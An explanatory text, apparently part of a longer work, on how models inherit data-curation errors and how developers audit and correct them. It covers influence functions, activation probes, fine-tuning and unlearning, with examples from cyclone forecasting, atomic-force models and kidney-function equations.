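Suppose 100 workers all earn $20 an hour, but the file lists 10 of them at $10. A model with a single prediction for everyone predicts $19. If the penalty is half the squared error, $H$ is 1 and each slope is the prediction minus the recorded value. For a test worker correctly listed at $20, a wrong record has an influence of $-(19-20)(19-10) = 9$ and a correct one has an influence of $-1$. Removing one wrong record means setting $\epsilon$ to $-0.01$, so the formula predicts that the test penalty will fall by 0.09. Retraining without that record lowers it by 0.087.

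The ranking reverses if the test record contains the same error. For a test worker listed at $10, a wrong record has an influence of $-81$, so it looks very helpful, and a correct one has an influence of $+9$. An auditor who takes test records from the same faulty file could delete the correct records.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, planted labeling errors to test whether influence functions would find them. In a set of handwritten fours and nines, they relabeled 20 percent of the nines as fours. Almost 90 percent of the relabeled images had influence scores above a chosen threshold, compared with 0.4 percent of the others. They then relabeled 20 percent of the positive cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert, where the scores of relabeled and other images overlapped much more. In one example, only three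 of the ten most harmful images had planted errors.

Part of the difference may arise because Jørgensen and colleagues calculated $H$ only for the last layer. The X-ray model has 11 million adjustable numbers, so the full $H$ would have about 121 trillion entries.

Newer methods make other approximations. *TRAK* (2023) computes the slopes for each record and compresses them with a random projection before combining them, usually over several trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that too much compression can make influential records indistinguishable from irrelevant ones. *Traceprop* (2026) lists more successors, including DataInf, LESS and TrackStar, and points out that none of them connects to records of where the data came from.

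An auditor without trusted test values can use *self-influence*, a record's influence on the model's prediction for that same record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) randomly changes 10 percent of the labels, then uses self-influence to rank records for people to check. Mislabeled records tend to stand out because few other records lead the model to predict their labels. Systematic errors, such as a database labeling every death cap edible, would be harder to find this way because the mislabeled records all lead the model to predict the same wrong label.

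Attribution can also be applied to model behaviors other than test errors. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behavior that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A developer worried about match bias could choose the predicted union wage gap and add up the influence of all the records with imputed earnings. But the formula assumes a small change, and removing those records would cut 30 percent of the file, so retraining without them and comparing the gaps would be safer.

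### A probe for imputed income

Nearly all the evidence that models pick up traces of how people made a dataset comes from images, where the traces include source tags, padding, X-ray markings, stains and scanners. The protein and weather studies looked mainly for biology and weather, and the influence studies looked for labels that researchers had changed on purpose. None of these studies tested whether activations separate imputed values from reported ones, or looked for effects of an exclusion rule.

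A reader could run such a test on the American Community Survey, using Folktables' task of predicting who has public health insurance. Income is one of the inputs, and the original survey files have allocation flags that mark which incomes were imputed. A network might benefit from recognizing imputed incomes, because an income taken from a donor record predicts a person's insurance less well than her own income does. The network might recognize some of them because the inputs also include age and employment status. For example, an income of $29,000 would be unusual for a teenager who is out of work.

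The first step is to train a neural network on the task without giving it the income flag, leaving out people whose insurance answer was imputed. The second is to record the network's activations for people outside its training data and train a probe to predict the flag from those activations. The probe's score means little without other scores to compare it with, all measured on the same people.

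| What the classifier uses to predict the flag | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, with a simple probe | The flag follows from single traits, such as age |
| Raw inputs, with gradient boosting | The flag follows from combinations of traits |
| Activations of an untrained copy of the network | Mixing the inputs at random makes the flag easier to read |
| Activations of the trained network | If it beats the simple probe and the untrained copy, training made the flag easier to read |

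A network computes its activations from its inputs, so the activations can't contain information about the flag that the inputs lack. A successful probe shows only that the activations hold this information in a form the probe can easily extract.

To find out whether the network uses it, the reader has to change the activations. Let $u$ be the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $u$ gives

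$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. For example, suppose a network has two activations, $h = (2, 1)$, and the probe direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $u \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. If the network's output is the first activation, the output falls from 2 to 0.8. If the output is 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, it is 1 both before and after. The probe would work equally well on both networks, but only the first network uses the direction the probe found.

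In a real network, the reader should also remove random directions that account for about as much variation as the flag's direction, since almost any large change can disturb the output. Training a second probe on $h'$ shows whether the flag can still be read from other directions. Neither test shows whether removing a direction would be a lasting repair.

A change in the predictions still wouldn't prove that the network responds to imputation. If young people skip the income question more often, the direction may partly represent age. The reader can reduce this problem with the paired design that Witte and colleagues used for scanners. This involves copying the record of each person who reported their income and replacing the income in the copy with a donor's, following the Census Bureau's matching rule as closely as possible. A probe trained to tell the copies from the originals can't rely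 on age, because both records in a pair have the same age.

### Information that is present, used or missing

*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that make predictions from tables. Probes test whether a quantity can be read from the activations, and replacing activations tests whether the model uses it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFNv2, a model that takes in a whole labeled table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. When they disabled part of its first block, the accuracy of a probe trained beforehand on a later layer fell by 37.6 percentage points. A new probe trained after the change still predicted the labels better than chance, so the information had survived, but in a form that the rest of the model could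 no longer use.

A failed probe is even harder to interpret. In TabPFNv2, the average accuracy of probes for the correct label rose from 0.47 to 0.78 between two neighboring layers, so testing only the earlier layer would have missed most of the signal. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found that probes for a formula's coefficients worked well within a single fit but failed on other fits, apparently because the model represents the same quantity differently in each fit.

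The network may also never learn to represent the flag. In the union example, 30 percent of earnings are imputed in both groups, so union membership doesn't help predict whose earnings are imputed, and a probe for the flag would do no better than chance. The model would still predict a wage gap of 0.14 instead of 0.20, because it can learn the wrong average from imputed records without distinguishing them from the rest.

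Exclusion is even harder to detect by probing, because the missing records have no activations to compare. A developer would have to find similar records elsewhere and run the model on them. If activations that normally rise with a storm's strength stopped rising for storms stronger than any in the training data, that would suggest where the forecast goes wrong. But the developer could use the same records to check the forecasts directly.

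## Correcting a model after training

If an audit finds that a model has inherited an error, the developer can sometimes correct it with a line of arithmetic. But if the dataset no longer contains the right answer, even training a new model won't help.

### Which losses are reversible

A user can undo a curation choice if each released value corresponds to exactly one true value. In the Sentinel-2 satellite images, for example, subtracting the offset of 1,000 brings back the original pixel value. No formula can undo a salary cap of $100,000, because salaries of $110,000 and $160,000 are both recorded as $100,000. Merged categories have the same problem, and a deleted record leaves no value to correct. Repairing these losses requires data from outside the file, such as tax records.

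Reversing a curation choice is harder in a model's output than in the data file, because the model predicts averages. Suppose an agency publishes disease counts as base-10 logarithms. Among towns with the same inputs, half had 10 cases and half had 1,000, so the file lists 1 and 3, and the model predicts 2. Reversing the logarithm gives 100 cases, but the true average is 505. Reversing the agency's change in the output recovers the exact average only if the agency added a constant to the counts or multiplied them by a constant.

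A shrunken gap between groups can be partly recovered. In the union example, match bias cut the wage gap from 0.20 to 0.14, or 70 percent of its true size, and dividing by 0.7 restores it. But suppose half the workers are in construction, where 10 percent of earnings are imputed, and half are in trucking, where 50 percent are. Both industries have the same share of union members, and each donor comes from the same industry as the worker whose earnings are imputed.

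| | Construction | Trucking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap the model learned | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Learned gap divided by 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The average gap is now right, but the gap for construction workers is further off than before. A developer with allocation flags could use a separate factor for each industry, but the same problem would then appear within each industry. A factor also can't be used to recover what a particular person who skipped the question earned.

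The available repairs range from changing one number to replacing the whole model.

| Method | What the developer needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the output | Some trusted values to compare with predictions | Applies one correction to cases that need different ones |
| Retraining the last layer | A small set of trusted records | Can't use information that earlier layers discarded |
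| Fine-tuning | A better dataset in the same format | Old errors persist, or the new data have their own |
| Joint training | The original data and a second source | The model learns the second source's conventions |
| Erasing a direction | Labels for the trait to erase | Removes useful information without adding the right answer |
| Corrective unlearning | A list of bad records, or similar examples | Bad records missing from the list keep their effect |
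| Full retraining | Corrected data and the full computing budget | Whatever the data still lack stays missing |

### Correcting the output

To correct a model's output without changing the model itself, a developer collects past predictions and trusted measurements, fits a formula that connects them, and applies it to new predictions.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, did this for GenCast, whose cyclone winds are too low because its training grid averages out the strongest ones. They were testing a new model, WeatherNext Cyclones, and wanted GenCast to be a strong competitor. They ignored GenCast's winds and calculated each storm's top wind speed in knots from its forecast central pressure $p$ in hectopascals:

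$$v = 6.70 \times (1010 - p)^{0.644}.$$

The correction estimates a storm's wind speed from its pressure, so 970 hPa gives 72 knots and 950 hPa gives 94. It substantially improved GenCast's intensity forecasts, but it assigns 94 knots to every 950 hPa storm, whether the storm is small and violent or broad and somewhat weaker.

Recalibration does the same for probabilities. If storms that a model gave a 30 percent chance of rapid strengthening strengthened 45 percent of the time, the forecaster replaces 30 with 45. This makes the probabilities accurate on average but doesn't help the forecaster tell which of those storms will strengthen.

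Forecasters also correct individual forecasts. For most of their cyclone comparisons, Alet and colleagues shifted each forecast to match the latest observation of the storm, then gradually reduced the shift to zero over 48 hours. This correction helps most in the first day or so.

### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's last layer combines the activations from earlier layers into a prediction. A developer can freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the last one, which takes few records because there are few numbers to adjust.

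Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three models that predict the forces on atoms in solid materials. The training data came mostly from calculations in which atoms settle toward their resting positions, where forces are small. Far from those positions, the models predicted forces that were too weak, as if the springs between the atoms were too soft. This error appeared in more than 90 percent of 1,000 compounds, and a single number could largely correct it.

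CHGNet, one of the models, was given a final multiplier fitted to a single structure with atoms far from their rest positions. For a compound of lithium, boron, phosphorus and oxygen, its predicted forces had risen by only 0.859 for every 1.0 in the reference calculation. The multiplier raised this slope to 0.965 and reduced the average error from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per angstrom. A perfect slope would have lowered the error only to 0.162, so the softness was easy to fix but accounted for only about 15 percent of the original error.

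Retraining all of CHGNet's parameters on ten structures lowered the error to 0.125. The test structures came from the same compound as the training structures, so the result doesn't show how the retrained model would perform on other materials.

### Fine-tuning on better data

Fine-tuning can adjust the whole model instead of one layer. For cyclones, ECMWF's operational analyses are better data than ERA5 because they show stronger storms.

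*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with ECMWF's physical ensemble, a set of about 50 parallel forecasts. For 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023, it uses models trained only on ERA5. For 53 cyclones from 2025, it uses two models fine-tuned on operational analyses: a version of GenCast and FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model.

The fine-tuned models predicted storm tracks very well. FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms that could be scored, and GenCast did so for 78 percent. In the earlier period, the figure for GenCast without fine-tuning was 68 percent.

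For intensity, however, both fine-tuned models forecast weaker winds and higher central pressures than the operational analyses showed, and the overall distributions were closer to ERA5's. The natural explanation is that fine-tuning did not remove the bias toward weak storms learned from ERA5, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove this. Chalumeau and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the storms and model versions differ between the two periods. ECMWF had also upgraded the ensemble used for comparison. A cleaner test would run one model on the same storms with and without fine-tuning.

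The models had evidently learned something from the operational analyses. The amount of fine detail in their global wind and pressure maps was closer to those analyses than to ERA5. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the analyses. If the models mostly rank storms correctly by strength, correcting their output may remove much of the remaining bias.

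Fine-tuning can also fail because of how the developer chose the new records. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted MACE, another model of atomic forces, to a liquid containing dissolved cobalt and lithium. They made two training sets of 50 structures each and calculated the correct energies and forces for both. They took all the structures in one set from the original model's simulation of the liquid. For the other, they fine-tuned the model after about every ten structures and used the improved version to generate the next ones.

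On 22 separate test structures, the original model's energy error was 21.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. Fine-tuning lowered it to 10.2 with the first set and 5.8 with the second. The labels were equally good in both sets, but the original model had generated structures with bonds that were too loose, so the first set contained too few realistic ones. The two fine-tuned models had almost identical force errors, so comparing those would not have revealed the problem. In a long simulation, however, the model trained on the first set produced chemical reactions that shouldn't have happened. The other model produced none, though Wong and Yang ran only one such simulation with each.

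### Joint training on observed storms

WeatherNext Cyclones was trained jointly on about 20 terabytes of gridded analyses and about 10 megabytes of IBTrACS records covering nearly 5,000 storms. Only the IBTrACS records had realistic peak winds.

The model works on a grid and IBTrACS is a table, so Alet and colleagues turned each storm record into maps. One map shows where storms are. At a point $x$, its value is

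$$E(x) = \sum_n \exp\left(-\frac{d_n(x)^2}{2 \times 120^2}\right),$$

where $d_n(x)$ is the distance in kilometers to the center of storm $n$. For a single storm, the value is 1 at the center, 0.61 at 120 kilometers and 0.14 at 240.

Other maps hold the storm's properties, such as its top wind speed and lowest pressure. The researchers copied each value into every grid cell within 120 kilometers of the center and left the rest blank. Errors in the blank cells don't count during training. For a storm like Typhoon Halong, every cell in that disc would have a target of about 165 knots (85 meters per second). Because this target is the storm's top wind speed rather than the average wind in a cell, the coarse grid no longer lowers it.

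A tracking program reads a forecast in six-hour steps. At each step, it finds the highest value on the location map near the storm's expected position, refines the center, and takes the wind speed from the property map at that point.

The researchers first trained the model for 532,000 steps on ERA5 alone. They then added the storm maps and, for 5,000 steps, adjusted only the last-layer weights that produce them. Next, they trained the whole model for 20,000 steps, and for another 18,000 with operational analyses in place of ERA5. The storm records therefore appeared in only about 7 percent of the training steps.

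For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, the model's average intensity forecast was more accurate than that of HAFS, a US physical hurricane model with a much finer grid. The difference was statistically significant from 12 to 78 hours ahead and was 3.75 knots at 72 hours. On a score that covers the whole range of forecasts, its errors were less than half those of ECMWF's ensemble and the corrected GenCast at many forecast lengths.

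GenCast is a smaller model with a different design, so that comparison doesn't show how much the storm records helped. An *ablation*, which removes one ingredient and repeats the test, is better evidence. Adding the storm records improved long-range track forecasts by about as much as making the forecast six hours later would have. Alet and colleagues also report that the records were needed to correct the weak intensities the model would learn from analyses alone.

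The coarse weather maps evidently contained more information about storm strength than anyone had extracted. ERA5's winds were too low to provide good labels for intensity, but its maps were still useful inputs. Adding the right labels from an outside table was enough to recover much of the intensity information that had seemed lost. AlphaFold 3's developers also added a second data source, although its structures were predicted rather than observed.

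This test can't reveal errors in how IBTrACS analysts estimate winds, because IBTrACS supplied both the training targets and the test answers. At longer range, the model's intensity forecasts were less accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's average of several models. Combining the two improved that average by 6 percent, so the older models still add useful information.

### Erasing an internal direction

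A developer can also permanently subtract a direction from a model's activations, for example to remove traces of the hospital an image came from. The developer needs records labeled by hospital and has to check that predictions improve.

An equation for kidney function shows what can go wrong, and its terms are easier to follow than directions in a network. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that a widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A higher result means healthier kidneys. According to CU Anschutz, a US patient needed a result below 20 to earn priority on the transplant waiting list. If the rest of the equation gave 18, a Black patient's result was 20.9, which was too high to earn priority.

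Statisticians fitted the equation's other terms with the multiplier in place, and Black adults have higher creatinine on average, so simply deleting the multiplier can bias the estimates for Black adults. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites research showing that deletion alone makes the equation underestimate their kidney function more. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* likewise found no bias among Black participants with poor kidney function when the multiplier was included, and concluded that removing it would introduce bias.

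Erasing a direction in a neural network carries the same risk, since the later layers were trained with that direction present. Erasure also can't repair an error like match bias if the error left no direction to erase.

### Unlearning wrong records

*Corrective unlearning* tries to remove the effect of bad training records without training a new model. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compares five ways of doing this for images with wrong labels. The simplest continues training on the good records alone, so the effect of the bad ones fades. Random relabeling gives each bad record a random label, then trains briefly on all the records. Gradient ascent reverses training on the bad records, adjusting the model to increase its error on them instead of reducing it.

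One of their datasets had 310,009 food photos, with an estimated 20 percent of the labels wrong.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.30% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19% | 9 minutes |
| Training on the good records | 72.84% | 36 minutes |
| Random relabeling | 73.10% | 41 minutes |
| Full retraining without the bad records | 74.19% | 422 minutes |

Random relabeling achieved about 60 percent of the improvement from full retraining in a tenth of the time. These are single runs, so the small differences between methods may be due to chance. In another experiment, 40 percent of labels were switched between similar-looking categories, which is closer to a systematic error. In that experiment, training on the good records achieved nearly 90 percent of the improvement from full retraining.

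Santana and Cordeiro measured accuracy but did not test whether the bad records still influenced the model. So far there is evidence that unlearning recovers much of the lost accuracy, but not that it removes the records' influence.

Developers also rarely identify every bad record. In this study, accuracy rose with the share of wrong labels identified, and finding even a quarter of them helped. The study did not test lists that included good records by mistake. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that even full retraining isn't the ideal to aim for when bad records remain in the data, because the new model learns from them again.

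Users of a public model often don't have its training data at all. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method that needs only a small set of examples with the same kind of error. The developer briefly trains the model on them, which makes the fault worse, and then moves the model's numbers $\theta$ in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta),$$

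where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. The developer has to know the type of error well enough to imitate it.

A model that has forgotten a wrong answer still has to learn the right one. If a dataset labels every death cap edible, removing those records leaves the model with no examples of death caps, so it needs new records with correct labels.

### Training again from the beginning

Full retraining is the most thorough repair if the developer has corrected the data. ECMWF's team replaced ERA5's overly cold stratospheric data with ERA5.1 before training AIFS-SUBS. But a new model trained on the same ERA5 winds would produce weak cyclones again. Retraining can also take a lot of computing. Training WeatherNext Cyclones took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for 560 days.

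An equation is easy to retrain. For the 2021 version of the kidney equation, researchers refitted the terms for age, sex and creatinine without race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a national task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the new version immediately. But if two groups with equally healthy kidneys have different average creatinine levels, an equation that ignores group membership will still be somewhat wrong for at least one of them. Another blood marker, cystatin C, avoids this problem but costs more and is less widely available.

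Cleaning can also remove useful data. Santana and Cordeiro tested a dataset in which some training images showed objects outside the model's ten categories and had arbitrary labels. Retraining without those images lowered accuracy from 95.11 to 93.77 percent when they made up 30 percent of the data, and to 90.98 percent when they made up 60 percent. Santana and Cordeiro think the stray images still taught the model useful visual patterns. Oddly, the starting accuracy was the same in both cases, and the size of the effect needs confirming.

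### What else a correction changes

A correction can make other predictions worse. If a forecaster multiplies all predicted winds by 1.3 to strengthen cyclones, a 20-knot breeze far from any storm becomes 26 knots. Chalumeau and colleagues recommend checking that any correction to intensity preserves the accuracy of storm positions and the relationship between wind and pressure.

New data come with their own curation choices. IBTrACS includes storms outside the tropics only if they were tropical at some stage, so WeatherNext Cyclones has no comparable records for ordinary winter storms. The model still learns its ordinary wind maps from gridded analyses, so a user who takes winds from those maps instead of the storm outputs doesn't get the full benefit of the new data. IBTrACS also has gaps in its records of how far strong winds extend in each of four directions. Alet and colleagues filled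 a missing direction with the average of the others. If all four were missing, they entered zero, which makes a storm of unrecorded size look the same as one without winds of that strength.

People and systems that use a model may depend on its old errors. A forecaster who has learned to add 20 knots to a model's underestimates of cyclone winds will overshoot once the developer corrects them. AI weather models depend on ERA5's biases in the same way. When Seo and colleagues adjusted American analyses from 2023 to work better with Aurora, the adjusted versions were consistently closer to ERA5 than the originals, so part of making the model work with newer data was apparently making those data more like ERA5.

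People can adapt to an error too. The US transplant system scores donor kidneys for quality, and until 2024 the score overstated the risk from hepatitis C given modern treatment. After the rules changed, surgeons used a larger share of kidneys from most groups of donors, but the increase for infected kidneys was not statistically significant. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* suggests that surgeons were already allowing for the error.

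Correcting a model doesn't undo the decisions already made with it. A new kidney equation gives a patient a better estimate, but it doesn't restore the years of waiting time she lost under the old one. According to UNOS, the organization that manages the waiting list, the US transplant network therefore let hospitals recalculate Black candidates' waiting times as if the race-neutral equation had been in use. In 2023 the network began requiring hospitals to do this. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. After the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people who gained time received a kidney during the study.

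The recalculation depended on old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, but 104 could not because they lacked the necessary laboratory results. Another 26 had already received a transplant, and nine had died.
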